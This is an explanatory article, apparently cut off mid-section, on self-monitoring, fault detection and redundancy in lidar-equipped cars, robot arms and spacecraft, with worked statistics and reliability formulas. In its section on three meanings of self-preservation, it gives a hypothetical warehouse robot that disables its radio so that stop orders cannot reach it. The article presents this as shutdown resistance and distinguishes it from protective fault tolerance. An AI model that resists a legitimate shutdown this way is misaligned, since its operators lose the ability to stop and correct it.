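# Self-monitoring and fault tolerance in robots, spacecraft and self-driving cars, and whether machines should be built to preserve themselves

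## What faults, redundancy and self-preservation mean in machines

Self-monitoring means fitting a machine with sensors and software that check its condition, such as how worn a bearing is, whether a motor still responds to commands, or whether a camera still returns usable images. Fault tolerance means designing the machine to keep working, or at least to stop without hurting anyone, after a part breaks. Spacecraft, aircraft, industrial robots and self-driving cars depend on both. People loosely call all of this "self-preservation", but the word covers several different things, only one of which is seriously controversial.

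### A lidar under mud

When a driverless car follows a truck down a wet farm road, the truck can throw mud onto the window of the car's lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application* (Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues at General Motors, 2023) describes how such a layer affects the sensor. A thin layer scatters the light on its way out and again on its way back, which shortens the sensor's range and leaves some objects undetected. As the layer thickens, it blocks the pulses completely, and part of the field of view goes blank.

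The car's software first has to detect the fault, which is hard because a lidar pointed at open sky gets nothing back, just as a blocked one does. The software can look for gaps in the point cloud, the three-dimensional set of points that the lidar produces. A gap that stays in the same place relative to the car while the scenery moves past suggests that something is blocking the lidar's window. Other methods compare the lidar with a second sensor, or compute a residual (the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of the healthy machine).

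*Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) divides fault handling into four steps. Detection determines whether a fault has occurred. Isolation locates it, and identification estimates how severe it is; engineers often call these steps diagnosis. Recovery removes the fault or reduces its effect.

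Isolating the fault matters here because an ageing laser can shorten a lidar's range just as mud does, as Chang and colleagues note, and a wiper can fix only the mud. The laser's voltage and current signals help to tell the two apart. The software must also estimate how severe the contamination is, and James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018) point out a trade-off in *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*. If the software overestimates the contamination, it discards reliable data about real objects, and if it underestimates the contamination, the car may drive on data that are no longer safe. A single verdict of "healthy" or "faulty" is therefore too coarse. For rain and fog, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, developed a monitoring method that marks which regions of the data are degraded and how badly,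 so that later processing can allow for it.

Recovering from mud mostly means cleaning it off. Waymo (2021), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, described a system of water-repellent films, pulsed air and wipers. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds heating elements and claims that the cleaning lets a car keep serving riders without pulling over. Both are Waymo's descriptions of its own product.

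If mud still shortens a sensor's range, the car can slow down enough to stop within that range, and it can rely more on its other sensors. Waymo (2026) describes cameras, lidar and radar as overlapping, with lidar and radar compensating when a camera's view is poor. Losing the lidar is harder to compensate for. Chang and colleagues write that the other sensors usually can't replace its distance information, and that the car may have to abandon autonomous driving when the lidar fails. That seems too strong for a car with good radar, which also measures distance, but how much the car loses clearly depends on its other sensors.

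If the sensors that still work are not enough to drive safely, the car ends the trip. It is meant to reach a stable, stopped state that the industry calls the minimal risk condition, which Waymo's safety report (2020) lists as the fallback that ensures a safe stop. On the standard scale of driving automation, as Goelles and colleagues explain, responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the vehicle at level 3. A driverless taxi is above that level, and it has no human driver to notice the dirt and take over. *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2019) concludes that a truly autonomous vehicle has to recognise the limits of its own system without outside help, and react to them.

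### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is a standard source for the distinction. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

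On the farm road, the mud is the fault. The error is in the car's internal picture of the world, which marks a stretch of road as empty because the lidar can't detect anything there. If the car then drives at a cyclist in that stretch, that is a failure. If the radar detects the cyclist and the software corrects the picture in time, the fault and the error still occurred, but they didn't cause a failure. Fault tolerance means stopping an error from becoming a failure.

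The chain also repeats at every level of a machine. A lidar that returns no points has failed, but for the car as a whole that failure is only a fault, which the car may or may not tolerate. Whether something counts as a failure therefore depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (2019), a survey, describes a drone with a stuck aileron, the hinged surface on the wing that controls roll. The autopilot compensates with the other controls, so the aileron's failure does not become a failure of the drone, although the extra drag may make it burn more fuel.

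Mud on a lidar may not strictly count as a fault. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and the muddy lidar's circuits all work. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough for the conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) puts environmental interference under the second standard but uses "fault" for both kinds of problem, as most people who work on machine perception do. The broad use makes sense for self-monitoring because a sensor that cannot detect the cyclist is dangerous whether the cause is mud or a failed circuit.

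Faults also differ in how they behave over time. A permanent fault, such as a cracked lens, stays until someone repairs it. A transient fault appears and then disappears, as when a burst of radiation corrupts a value in memory. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose connector losing contact on rough roads. Usage varies, and Avižienis and colleagues apply "intermittent" to both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults. Repeating an operation can get past a fault that is temporary, but not one that is permanent.

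A gradual fault, unlike a sudden one, worsens over time. Mud buildup and wear in a spinning lidar's moving parts are gradual, so software can track the trend and call for service before anything stops. A power connection can fail without such warning. Chang and colleagues observe that a loosening connector still delivers power, so no signal reveals the problem until contact breaks. The machine needs to detect faults of this kind quickly after they occur and have something to fall back on.

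Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. The simplest kind is a second copy of the same part. Identical copies help if they fail independently, and Avižienis and colleagues stress the importance of that assumption. A design mistake is present in every copy, so tolerating it takes separately designed versions. Dirt can also affect identical copies together, as when mud covers two lidars side by side on one roof. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several redundant units. Using different kinds of sensors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal too. Goelles and colleagues say cost limits how far carmakers can follow military and civil aviation in duplicating sensors.

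Redundancy can also hide the failure of its own parts. If the software blends the sensors so well that the ride stays smooth, nobody may notice that one has stopped contributing, and there will be no spare for the next fault. Avižienis and colleagues warn about this for fault masking in general, and Possenti and colleagues make a similar complaint about sensor-fusion software, which can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A machine therefore needs to detect faults even when it is already coping with them. The usual measure of success is coverage, the probability that the machine detects and handles a fault correctly once it has occurred. With a coverage of 0.99, the machine fails to do so for one fault in a hundred on average, even if a working spare is available.

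### When switching off is safe

The easiest response to a fault is to cut the power. This is also the best response for a factory arm at rest whose brakes spring shut when the current stops, because the arm holds its position and the worst result is lost production. A design that goes to a harmless state after a fault is fail-safe. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. This definition doesn't require switching the machine off, and whether doing so is harmless depends on the machine's physical state at that moment.

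An aircraft in flight has no harmless off state, since it needs lift and control until it is on the ground. The survey of multi-robot systems notes that an engine failure alone may lead a drone to crash. A two-legged robot in mid-stride can't safely lose power either. Its joints go slack, and a body with its weight a metre above the floor comes down in about half a second if nothing slows it. A car is an in-between case because it can stop safely, but only after some time. From 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second), braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres. During those ten seconds the car needs brakes, steering and some view of the road to avoid hitting something or stopping in the wrong place.

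Machines like these have to be fail-operational for at least some functions, meaning that those functions continue after a fault. The requirement can cover just a few functions for a short time. A car whose lidar fails must keep steering and braking until it has stopped in a reasonably safe place. It can then switch off, like the factory arm, without completing its trip. Many machines combine the two designs, with enough fail-operational capacity to reach a state in which switching off is safe. A spacecraft cannot pull over, but it has a related safe mode, in which it secures power, temperature and communication and waits for instructions.

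Stopping also has drawbacks. Avižienis and colleagues list availability (readiness to deliver service) and safety among the attributes that can conflict. A car that stopped at every splash would be very safe but useless. Stopping too often can even reduce safety if it happens in live traffic.

### Three meanings of self-preservation

In its weakest sense, "self-preservation" means avoiding damage, or self-protection. Chang and colleagues describe a lidar whose heat-conducting joints have loosened, so its temperature climbs and its components have to power down to prevent permanent harm. The lidar protects itself by switching off, which suggests that protecting the hardware and staying in operation are different aims.

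Another sense is keeping a safety-critical function going after a fault, as the autopilot does with the stuck aileron. The aim is to protect the function and the people who depend on it, which can conflict with avoiding damage to the hardware. For example, a car with a burst tyre may ruin the wheel by rolling on to the hard shoulder, but its designers would be right to have it do so.

The third sense of self-preservation is a machine keeping itself running, even against a legitimate order to stop. For example, a warehouse robot's software might have the goal of completing as many deliveries as possible. When an operator orders it to shut down, the software disables the radio receiver so that no further stop orders arrive. This only gains the robot more running time, since no part is overheating and stopping would put no bystander at risk.

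Dependability research already has terms for this difference. Avižienis and colleagues call the period of incorrect service after a failure an outage, and they reserve "shutdown" for an intentional halt by an authorised entity. Fault tolerance is meant to prevent outages. A shutdown is not a failure, so it gives a fault-tolerant system nothing to repair. They define correct service as service that implements what the system is *intended* to do, and a machine that keeps running against its operator's valid order is hardly delivering that.

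The muddy car shows that the first two senses do not entail the third. It can clean its window, cool its electronics, navigate by radar when the lidar stops working and steer itself to the roadside. Its designers could let a remote operator end the trip at any time without changing any of this protective software. If the order comes at 108 kilometres per hour, the car should still take its ten seconds to brake before it powers down. If it switches off once it has stopped, it was carrying out the order safely, even though the delay might have looked like resistance.

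Some monitoring programs restart any process that halts, and a carelessly written one may restart a process that an operator halted on purpose. This would be shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a switch-off ordered by someone entitled to order it, but its cause would be a design mistake in a few lines of code. Shutdown resistance alone is therefore weak evidence that a machine has the goal of keeping itself running. Rejecting a command to stop also counts as shutdown resistance only if the command is legitimate. When a thief tries to disable a delivery robot, rejecting his command is ordinary security. The distinction works only if the machine can reliably establish who is entitled to give the order.

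### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about faults, redundancy and self-preservation in machines rest on very different kinds of evidence. For example, engineers can use a mathematical model to prove how much safety a second lidar adds if the two fail independently, but they need other evidence to establish that they do. There is good reason to doubt it, since a truck on a wet road can spray mud on both lidars at once.

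A laboratory test can establish cause and effect because the experimenter introduces the fault and knows exactly when it began. Possenti and colleagues built a toolkit that adds artificial faults, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, lidar and radar data and labels every affected frame. But such tests cover only the faults their designers included, and an artificial smear on recorded data may not reproduce the effect of real mud on a sensor. A test of whether a machine resists being switched off can show that it does so in that set-up, but usually not why, or how often it would do so elsewhere.

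Field records, such as flight logs and accident reports, include faults that nobody anticipated. The causes are hard to identify from these records because several things tend to go wrong at once. The records also rarely show how many machines coped with the same conditions, such as muddy cars that drove without incident, and companies choose much of what they publish. A written rule, such as a safety standard or a spacecraft's mission rules, is good evidence of what an organisation has decided should come first when the machine's survival conflicts with something else, but tests and records are needed to show whether the machine complies.

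Whether a machine *should* have its own survival as a goal has to be settled by argument rather than by data on things like lidar cleaning, because the answer depends on what the machine is for and who may stop it. The arguments can still rely on factual premises, such as the claim that a machine pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, and those premises can be tested.

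## How a machine calculates that one of its parts is failing

A machine's software has to infer whether every part still works from the sensor readings and the commands it has sent to the motors, because it can't observe faults directly. Most methods start from a residual, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value.

Suppose a delivery robot's software predicts a speed of 2.0 metres per second from the power driving its wheels, but a sensor measures 1.7. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives a residual of −0.3. If the threshold is 0.2 in either direction, the software raises an alarm. Choosing what to predict and deciding how large a residual must be to indicate a fault are harder than the arithmetic.

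A robot arm's position is often a poor signal for detecting a failing motor, because a feedback controller sends a larger command to the weakening motor and keeps the arm on its path. Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, use power instead. They multiply the commanded torque by the measured speed and subtract the power that the planned movement should take. Positions can be uninformative even without a controller that hides the fault. De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, simulates a two-joint arm whose motors each cut out for several seconds, and the joint angles give no clear sign of it.

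Engineers also monitor vibration and sound. The review *Fault Types and Diagnostic Methods of Manipulator Robots* lists motor current as a signal for diagnosing gearboxes, bearings, cables and screws, which is convenient because many motor drives already measure it.

### Setting the threshold

A fixed threshold of 0.2 ignores how noisy the readings are. The delivery robot's residuals might typically scatter by 0.1 metres per second on a smooth floor and by 0.2 on gravel, so a residual of −0.3 is suspicious on the floor and ordinary on the gravel. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a machine's state, can allow for this because it calculates how large its prediction errors should be. Engineers call its residual the innovation, $\nu$, and they test it by dividing its square by its expected variance $S$:

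$$d = \frac{\nu^2}{S}$$

$S$ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. If the machine is healthy, the model is right, and the errors are normally distributed, then $d$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 in 5% of tests, 10.8 in 0.1% of tests, and 23.9 in one test per million. On the smooth floor, $S$ is 0.01 and $d$ is 9, a value that would be exceeded in only about 0.3% of tests on a healthy robot. On gravel, $S$ is 0.04 and $d$ is 2.25, which would be exceeded in 13% of tests. For several readings at once, the test becomes $d = \nu^{T} S^{-1} \nu$, with one degree of freedom per reading.

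This test looks at each moment separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting drift. The cumulative-sum test adds the evidence up. It divides each residual by its standard deviation to get $z_t$, and keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The constant $k$, often set at 0.5, keeps the total near zero while the residuals scatter around zero. If the residuals stay above zero, the total climbs, and the software raises an alarm once the total passes a limit $h$. A second total, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects drift in the other direction.

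Cumulative sums can detect a small, lasting error much sooner than separate tests can. Suppose a sensor has drifted by one standard deviation and stays there, and the software runs one test a second. With the chi-squared limit of 23.9, each test has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of detecting the drift, so the average wait is over five hours. A pair of cumulative sums with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 13$ detects the same drift after about 26 seconds on average, with no more false alarms than the chi-squared test. Both figures assume that successive errors are independent, which real errors often aren't.

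Neither test detects a fault if the residual stays small. A Kalman filter keeps correcting its estimate towards the sensor's reading, so when a sensor drifts slowly, the estimate may drift with it. The software then needs a second source of information to compare the sensor with.

### Estimating an unexpected torque

For a robot joint, a useful residual is the torque that the model can't account for. Take a single joint with inertia $J$ and speed $\omega$. The motor supplies a torque $\tau_m$, which has to overcome gravity $g$ and the expected friction $f$, and an unexpected torque $\tau_u$ may act on the joint as well:

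$$J\dot{\omega} = \tau_m - g - f + \tau_u$$

Solving this for $\tau_u$ requires the acceleration $\dot{\omega}$. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) explains that this fails in practice because robots typically measure only position, and differentiating it twice adds too much noise.

De Luca and Mattone (2003), in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, avoided the problem by using momentum, $p = J\omega$, which needs only the speed. The software adds up the known torques over time to predict the momentum, and compares that with the momentum it calculates from the measured speed:

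$$r(t) = K\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t (\tau_m - g - f + r)\,ds\right]$$

The residual $r$ also appears inside the integral, which feeds the current estimate back into the prediction. Differentiating both sides gives $\dot{r} = K(\dot{p} - \tau_m + g + f - r)$. By the equation of motion, $\dot{p}$ equals $\tau_m - g - f + \tau_u$, so the known torques cancel:

$$\dot{r} = K(\tau_u - r)$$

The residual $r$ therefore moves towards the unexpected torque at a rate set by $K$, and the software doesn't have to calculate an acceleration. With $K$ at 50 per second, a value De Luca uses, $r$ reaches 63% of a sudden torque in 20 milliseconds and 95% in 60. Engineers call this calculation a momentum observer.

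In an arm with several joints, the inertia depends on posture, and the model needs extra terms for how the joints push on one another. The method still works, and in theory each joint's residual responds only to the unexpected torque at that joint. Haddadin and colleagues list arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB among the commercial products that use their methods.

The main weakness is that $\tau_u$ lumps together everything the model leaves out. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the commanded torque that the motor really delivers, and $\Delta f$ is friction beyond what the model expects, then

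$$\tau_u = \tau_{\text{contact}} - \Delta f - (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m$$

If a joint is lifting a load with a commanded torque of 20 newton metres and the residual settles at −2, the motor may be delivering only 90% of the commanded torque, dry grease may have added 2 newton metres of friction, or somebody may be leaning on the arm. All three produce the same residual. De Luca describes engineers who made use of this ambiguity by treating friction as a "permanent fault", estimating it from the residual and compensating for it.

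Watching the arm for longer can separate the causes. If the arm lowers the load, friction changes direction and its part of the residual becomes +2, whereas the weak motor is still holding the load up and still falls short by about 2. A collision tends to be sudden and can affect several joints. As Haddadin and colleagues show, a contact on the third link of an arm generally disturbs the residuals of the first three joints and leaves the later ones at zero, while a weak motor at the third joint disturbs only that joint's residual. A contact on the first link disturbs only the first residual, so it still looks like a fault in the first motor. In *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca report detecting and isolating both motor faults and collisions on a two-link arm with a flexible forearm, but only in simulation.

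Garcia and colleagues give some idea of how much a longer record helps. They trained neural networks to classify ten-second simulated arm movements as healthy or as showing a weak motor, extra friction or vibration. A network given residuals from a momentum observer classified 97% of test runs correctly. A network given a single residual for the energy of the whole arm classified 85% correctly and often confused one cause with another. For runs in one band of joint speeds with a motor that had lost 2 to 5% of its torque, it detected 85% of the faults but attributed 53% of the runs to friction. All the faults were at one joint, known in advance, and the networks had no category for collisions.

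Real arms are harder to model. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), a momentum observer performed well on a simulated arm moving in a circle without contact, but on the real arm its output depended heavily on posture. Haddadin and colleagues recommend recording the largest residual over many contact-free movements and setting the threshold slightly above it. They acknowledge that the arm may then miss light contacts and react late to soft ones. A smaller gain $K$ filters out more noise but adds delay, and *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that the choice of gain can, in extreme cases, cause false contact detections.

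### Working out which part has failed

With several residuals, the software can look at which ones have crossed their thresholds. Suppose a robot measures its speed with a wheel sensor, a lidar and GPS, and computes the difference between each pair. Each fault then produces a different pattern:

| Faulty sensor | Wheel minus lidar | Lidar minus GPS | Wheel minus GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | Large | Small | Large |
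| Lidar | Large | Large | Small |
| GPS | Small | Large | Large |

If two sensors fail in different ways at once, all the differences are large and the table doesn't show which two are at fault. According to De Luca, when faults in a mechanical system may occur together, software can detect and isolate at most as many of them as the system has degrees of freedom, which is two for a two-joint arm. If only one fault occurs at a time, a table of this kind can distinguish four possible faults on the same arm, two in the motors and two in the force sensor.

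Tables like this require somebody to list the faults in advance. Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, both from 1987, start instead from a description of how each part behaves when healthy. If the observations contradict that description, at least one of the parts involved must be faulty, and those parts together are called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of faulty parts that includes at least one member of every conflict and no unnecessary members.

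Suppose the wheel sensor in the example disagrees with both the lidar and GPS, which agree with each other. The conflicts are {wheel, lidar} and {wheel, GPS}. A fault in the wheel sensor alone would explain both conflicts, and so would faults in both the lidar and GPS. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, the first explanation is about a thousand times as likely as the second.

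But the faults may not be independent. In a long, smooth tunnel, GPS loses its signal and may keep returning its last position, while the lidar returns the same readings along every stretch of wall. Both can then indicate that the robot is standing still, so the software diagnoses a fault in the wheel sensor, which is the only sensor working. NASA used consistency-based diagnosis in Remote Agent, software it flew on a spacecraft.

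### Checking camera, radar and lidar against each other

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. One test compares the obstacles that the camera software detects with those that the lidar software detects. If the lists differ, one of the two has probably made a mistake, although the test may have raised a false alarm. The monitor runs many such tests and searches for the smallest or most probable set of faults that explains the results. It treats each piece of perception software as a black box, so it can check neural networks whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

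Some checks need only one sensor. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives as examples a camera image that is suddenly very dark and lidar points that all coincide. Antonante and colleagues add checks for consistency over time, since a pedestrian shouldn't vanish from the middle of the field of view.

Comparing two sensors' lists of objects fails when both sensors miss the same object, because the lists still match. Antonante and colleagues recognise that two classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Yet the probabilistic model they recommend treats each fault as an independent chance to trigger the test. If the test detects either fault alone 90% of the time, the model gives it a 99% chance of triggering when both are present. When both sensors miss the same cyclist, the true chance is close to zero. Antonante and colleagues allow other models,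 and a designer who expects shared blind spots should use one.

Different kinds of sensors share fewer blind spots, but their readings can also differ when no sensor is faulty. A lidar beam may pass through a glass door that the camera detects, and the two sensors differ in range and timing. The software has to allow for these differences before it flags either sensor as faulty.

An empty reading from a single sensor, like that of the lidar pointed at open sky, is hard to interpret because it is about equally probable whether the view is clear or blocked. The software can check for something that should be visible, such as the road surface or a building on the map. If that is missing too, the sensor is probably blocked. A second kind of sensor can provide the same evidence, but Tesla's degradation detection has to work for cars that drive mainly by camera.

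### Estimating how long a worn part will last

The methods so far detect a fault that already exists. For gradual wear, the software can also estimate the remaining useful life, meaning the time until the part no longer meets its specification. A common approach models the wear $X$ as a steady trend plus random variation:

$$dX = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $\mu$ is the average wear rate, $W$ is a random walk and $\sigma$ sets its size. The part's life ends when $X$ first reaches its limit. If the remaining margin is $m$, the expected time to reach the limit is $m/\mu$ and the variance of that time is $m\sigma^2/\mu^3$.

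Suppose the play in a gearbox is 4 units below its limit and grows by 0.01 units an hour, with $\sigma$ at 0.05. The expected remaining life is 400 hours, with a standard deviation of 100. An operator who accepts a 5% chance that the gearbox reaches its limit before service can schedule the service at about 260 hours. When only 1 unit is left, the expected remaining life is 100 hours with a standard deviation of 50, so the standard deviation has risen from a quarter of the expected remaining life to half.

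The calculation also treats the wear rate as known, but the software has to estimate it from noisy data. A true rate of 0.008 would give an expected 500 hours, and 0.0125 would give 320. The rate also depends on how hard the machine works. Alkassas, Le Ny and Yacout (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Self-Healing Mechanisms in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe controllers that reduce a motor's torque to slow its wear, which changes the quantity the software is predicting. They also cover refinements such as wear rates that change over a part's life, but criticise the studies they review of such models for relying on simulation without experimental validation.

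### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate test can give mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. A machine that has one real fault per 10,000 hours and runs one test a second runs 36 million tests for each fault. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the machine gets 36 false alarms for each real fault. Even if the test never misses a fault, only 1 alarm in 37, or about 3%, is genuine.

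With the momentum observer, Garcia and colleagues' network wrongly flagged 0.19% of healthy ten-second runs. An arm that repeated such movements continuously would make 360 an hour and trigger about two false alarms every three hours. This estimate isn't entirely fair, because three quarters of the network's training runs contained a fault. Engineers could also make the network more cautious about raising alarms in real use, though it would then miss more of the weak faults.

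A persistence check reduces false alarms by requiring that the residual stay above the threshold for several tests in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm from one in a million to one in a trillion. But a bump or a burst of interference often lasts longer than one test. If one false result has a 10% chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row reduces the 36 false alarms to about 0.36, and roughly three quarters of all alarms are genuine.

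Requiring three threshold crossings in a row delays detection. With tests one second apart, it adds two seconds even for an obvious fault, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. The delay is longer for weak faults. If a fault pushes the residual over the threshold only half the time, a single crossing takes 2 tests on average, but three in a row take 14. Testing faster shortens the wait, though readings taken close together tend to share the same noise. In an experiment where a motor lost 10% of its power, De Luca's software declared a fault only after the filtered residual had stayed above its threshold for 0.02 seconds, or 20 samples.

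The acceptable delay depends on what the alarm does. A false alarm that only adds a line to a maintenance log does little harm, so the threshold can be low. It makes sense to require stronger evidence before stopping a car on a motorway, unless the possible fault makes waiting more dangerous than stopping.

### Faults the calculation can't cover

All of these probabilities depend on the model being right. A residual can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, provided the fault changes something the machine measures and predicts. Identifying that fault is harder. The network that Garcia and colleagues trained has only four possible answers, so it would have to label a collision as one of them. Antonante and colleagues assume that designers know the possible failures, and argue that this isn't restrictive because designers can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. That seems too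 optimistic, because adding the label doesn't create a test that responds to the unknown fault, and no calculation within the model can give the probability of a fault it omits.

The monitor can also be faulty. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* points out that a highly autonomous robot has to diagnose itself with sensors that may have failed. If a joint's speed sensor reads too high, for example, the momentum observer calculates the wrong momentum and can report an unexpected torque that doesn't exist. A crashed monitor is harder to notice because it raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor on a healthy machine. Engineers can add a watchdog, a separate timer that triggers a restart if the monitor stops sending a regular signal. The watchdog won't detect a monitor that sends its signal on time but calculates the wrong answer. Engineers can look for that by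 feeding in artificial versions of the faults they anticipate and checking that the monitor raises an alarm.

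## How much reliability redundancy adds, in theory and in tests

A machine that detects a fault often needs another unit to take over. How much reliability that unit adds depends on the chance that it has failed too, and on whether the machine can tell which unit is working. The gain is easy to calculate if units fail independently, but in tests of sensors, programs and neural networks they often don't.

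### Voting among three copies

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. His basic method was to send the same input to three identical machines and accept the result that at least two of them produce.

Suppose each copy works with probability $R$, and the copies fail independently. The system works if all three copies work, or if exactly two do:

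$$R_{\text{voted}} = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

If $R$ is 0.9, the voted system works with probability 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. If $R$ is 0.5, voting makes no difference. Below 0.5, voting makes the system less reliable than a single copy, because wrong copies are usually in the majority. At $R = 0.4$, the voted system works with probability 0.352.

The voter can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, and each copy fails with probability $q = 1 - R$, the system's chance of failure is

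$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

When $q$ is 0.1, a voter that errs 1% of the time raises the chance of failure from 2.8% to 3.7%, and one that errs 8% of the time removes the whole gain from redundancy. Von Neumann also considered long chains in which each vote feeds the next. If the voters err less than one time in six, the chain's error rate settles slightly above that of a single voter. Otherwise the final output is no better than a coin toss.

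To do better, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires and put voting elements throughout the machine. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that malfunction in 0.5% of operations, he calculated that limiting errors to one every eight hours would require bundles of 14,000 wires. He called this impractical for the technology of the time. He also admitted that a constant error rate was unrealistic, since a part's reliability can change with its age, history and surroundings.

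### Why voting suits short missions

Voting can shorten a machine's average life. Suppose each unit fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that a single unit lasts $1/\lambda$ on average. With three units running, the first failure comes after $1/(3\lambda)$ on average. The remaining two run for another $1/(2\lambda)$ before one of them fails, and the last unit can't form a majority alone. The average life of the voted system is therefore

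$$\frac{1}{3\lambda} + \frac{1}{2\lambda} = \frac{5}{6\lambda}$$

which is five sixths of the life of one unit. Voting still helps early on. If a unit lasts 10,000 hours on average, it has a 1% chance of failing during a 100-hour mission, and the voted system has a 0.03% chance. After about 6,900 hours each unit is more likely than not to have failed, and a single unit becomes the better choice. At 10,000 hours a single unit has a 37% chance of still working, compared with 31% for the voted system.

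Repair greatly extends the system's average life. If technicians replace a failed unit in ten hours on average, the system fails only if a second unit breaks before the first is replaced. With repairs at rate $\mu$, the average life becomes $(5\lambda + \mu)/(6\lambda^2)$, or about 1.7 million hours in this example. The technicians have to know about the first failure, so the machine must record which unit disagreed.

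A machine that nobody can reach for repairs has to carry spares. Each unpowered spare that doesn't age and always starts when needed adds $1/(3\lambda)$ to the average life. One spare therefore raises it from 8,300 hours to 11,700, which is far less than repair achieves.

### When the machine mishandles a fault

Two units can't outvote each other. If they disagree, the machine has to work out which one is faulty, and it may get this wrong. Engineers include this risk in the calculation through the coverage, $c$:

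$$R_{\text{pair}} = R^2 + 2cR(1-R)$$

The first term is the chance that both units work. The second is the chance that exactly one works and the machine successfully relies on it. If $R$ is 0.99 and coverage is perfect, the pair fails with probability 0.0001. Reducing coverage to 0.95 raises this to about 0.0011, with mishandled faults causing roughly ten times as many failures as double breakdowns. At a coverage of 0.5, the formula reduces to $R$, so the second unit adds no reliability.

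Better fault detection can therefore improve reliability more than better parts can. Starting from a coverage of 0.95, halving each unit's chance of failure reduces the pair's chance of failure to about 0.0005. Raising coverage to 0.99 with the original units reduces it to 0.0003.

### One cause, several failures

All of these formulas assume that units fail independently. The beta-factor model is a simple way to drop that assumption. It takes a unit's failure probability $Q$ and assigns a fraction $\beta$ of it to causes that disable every unit at once. Two units then fail together with probability

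$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

With $Q$ at 0.001 and $\beta$ at 5%, the probability that both units fail is about 0.000051. If the units were independent it would be 0.000001, so the shared causes make joint failure about fifty times as likely. In the model, a third identical unit hardly helps, because the shared causes disable it as well. This is crude, since a real cause may disable only two units out of three. The result also depends almost entirely on $\beta$, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

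Like dirt, strong light can affect different kinds of sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that it can overexpose a car's cameras and saturate its lidar, and that this significantly increased safety violations. Possenti and colleagues also point to software faults, which can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and calibration faults, which can shift the objects one sensor detects relative to another's while each sensor still appears healthy.

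Counting sensors is therefore a poor way to judge redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends looking at which capabilities and failure conditions the sensors cover, and on which sides of the vehicle. For example, a car with five forward-facing sensors may have no backup for its only left-facing one.

### Units that send conflicting values

Voting also assumes that every voter receives the same inputs. A faulty unit can violate this assumption by sending different values to different recipients, for example when its output voltage is so close to the threshold between 0 and 1 that one receiver reads a 1 and another a 0. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared computers to generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

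Three units can't tolerate one such fault by exchanging ordinary messages. Suppose a speed sensor sends its reading to computers A and B, which then send each other the value they received. Healthy computers must use the same value, and if the sensor is healthy, that must be the value it sent.

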